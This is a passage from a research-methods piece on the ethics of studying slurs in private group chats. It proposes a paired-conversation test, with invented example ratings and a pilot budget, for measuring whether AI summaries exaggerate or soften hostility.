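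Consent is harder to get for private conversations because everyone in a chat has some claim over it. Leo can agree to share his own messages, but he can't agree on behalf of Rafi, who may not want strangers to read "Takes one to know one". Researchers also need to know who belongs to which group, so they end up with records of people's race and sexuality. They should collect as little of this information as they can and delete it when the study ends, as Chance and colleagues promised to do. With only six annotators, somebody who knows them could work out who said what, even from anonymous results.

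Belonging to a broad category doesn't always make someone an insider to a particular word. The trans interviewee who saw the f-word as gay men's language would count as an insider in a study that recruited "LGBTQ+ people". Researchers should ask people how they relate to the word itself, including whether anyone has used it against them or they use it with friends.

No participant in these studies was elected to represent a community, and Chance and colleagues told annotators to answer from their own experience and not as representatives. A company that consults thirty gay men can report what those thirty thought, but it shouldn't say that "the gay community" has approved its system, particularly if a third of them objected.

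### A proposed test for summaries

The studies above mostly ask people to judge single posts. The following design for testing summaries is a proposal, not an established method.

Researchers would pay groups of friends to write short conversations the way they normally talk, including slurs if they use them. Each group would write two versions of each conversation that differ in one fact. Writing new conversations avoids exposing anybody's private messages, and everyone involved can consent beforehand.

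| What differs | First version | Second version | What the summary should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply | Rafi jokes back | Rafi says he has told Leo to stop | Report the objection |
| Who used the slur | Leo calls Rafi the f-word | Leo says that a stranger called Rafi the f-word | Attribute the word to the stranger |
| The speaker | Leo has said he is gay | Leo has said he is straight | Report what Leo said about himself, if it mentions this |
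| The audience | Tom is in the chat | Tom isn't in the chat | Say whether Tom could have read it |
| Nothing important | Rafi baked a cake | Rafi baked a pie | Change only the cake |

The last pair is a control. If an irrelevant detail like a pie makes a summary more hostile, the model's descriptions vary for no good reason, and differences between the other pairs are weaker evidence.

Four kinds of people would judge the results, and the researchers would report their answers separately.

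| Who | What they are asked | Why their answers aren't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| The speakers | Does the summary describe what you meant? | They may want to look better than they were |
| The people targeted | Does it describe what was done to you? | They can't know everything the speaker intended |
| Other members of the targeted group | How hostile is this conversation? | They don't know these friends |
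| Outsiders | How hostile is this conversation? | They may miss a code or an in-group use |

The last two groups would be divided at random. Half would read the full conversation and half only the summary, and everyone would rate its hostility from 0 to 10. If the readers of the summary see more hostility than the readers of the conversation, the difference is the *smearing score*. If they see less, it is the *laundering score*. Here are invented ratings for the chat about the cake, using a vague summary that mentions "some rude remarks" in both versions:

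| Version | Readers of the full chat | Readers of the summary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafi jokes back | 2 | 4 | Smearing, 2 |
| Rafi objects | 7 | 4 | Laundering, 3 |

Separate scores show that the model's summaries made one conversation seem worse than it was and the other seem milder. Averaging the scores would hide this, because the two errors nearly cancel out and leave the summaries only half a point too mild. Readers of the full chats saw a difference of 5 points between the versions, while readers of the summaries saw none because the model had left out the fact that made the difference.

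Within each group, the test should compare people who read the summary with people who read the full conversation. Otherwise, a difference between gay and straight readers could look like an error in the summary. When readers of the full conversation disagree, readers of a fair summary should disagree in much the same way. If the summary makes everyone certain instead, it has hidden something, even if the average rating is correct.

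Thirty readers per group would be a reasonable minimum for each version. If ratings vary by about 2.5 points from person to person, a difference of less than about 1.3 points on a single conversation could easily be due to chance. There are too few speakers and targets for statistics, so the researchers should report what those people say about each summary, especially any statement they call false and anything important they say is missing.

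One weakness of the test is that a friend who objects because the script calls for it hasn't really been hurt, so people who have received similar abuse should check that the hostile versions are believable. The conversations will also be shorter than most real chats, so a model is less likely to miss the crucial message. Researchers could hide the same exchange among several hundred ordinary messages to see whether it still appears in the summary. They should keep the conversations private, because a model trained on them could learn the expected answers.

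A pilot with ten pairs would have 20 conversations and, for one model, 20 summaries. Thirty readers from each of the two groups would have to rate each conversation and summary, which makes 2,400 ratings. Nobody should see the same pair twice, so each reader could give at most ten ratings and the pilot would need 240 people. At five minutes per rating and $15 an hour, the readers would cost about $3,000, plus payment for the friends who write and check the conversations. Testing a second model would cost about half as much, since only its summaries would need new ratings.
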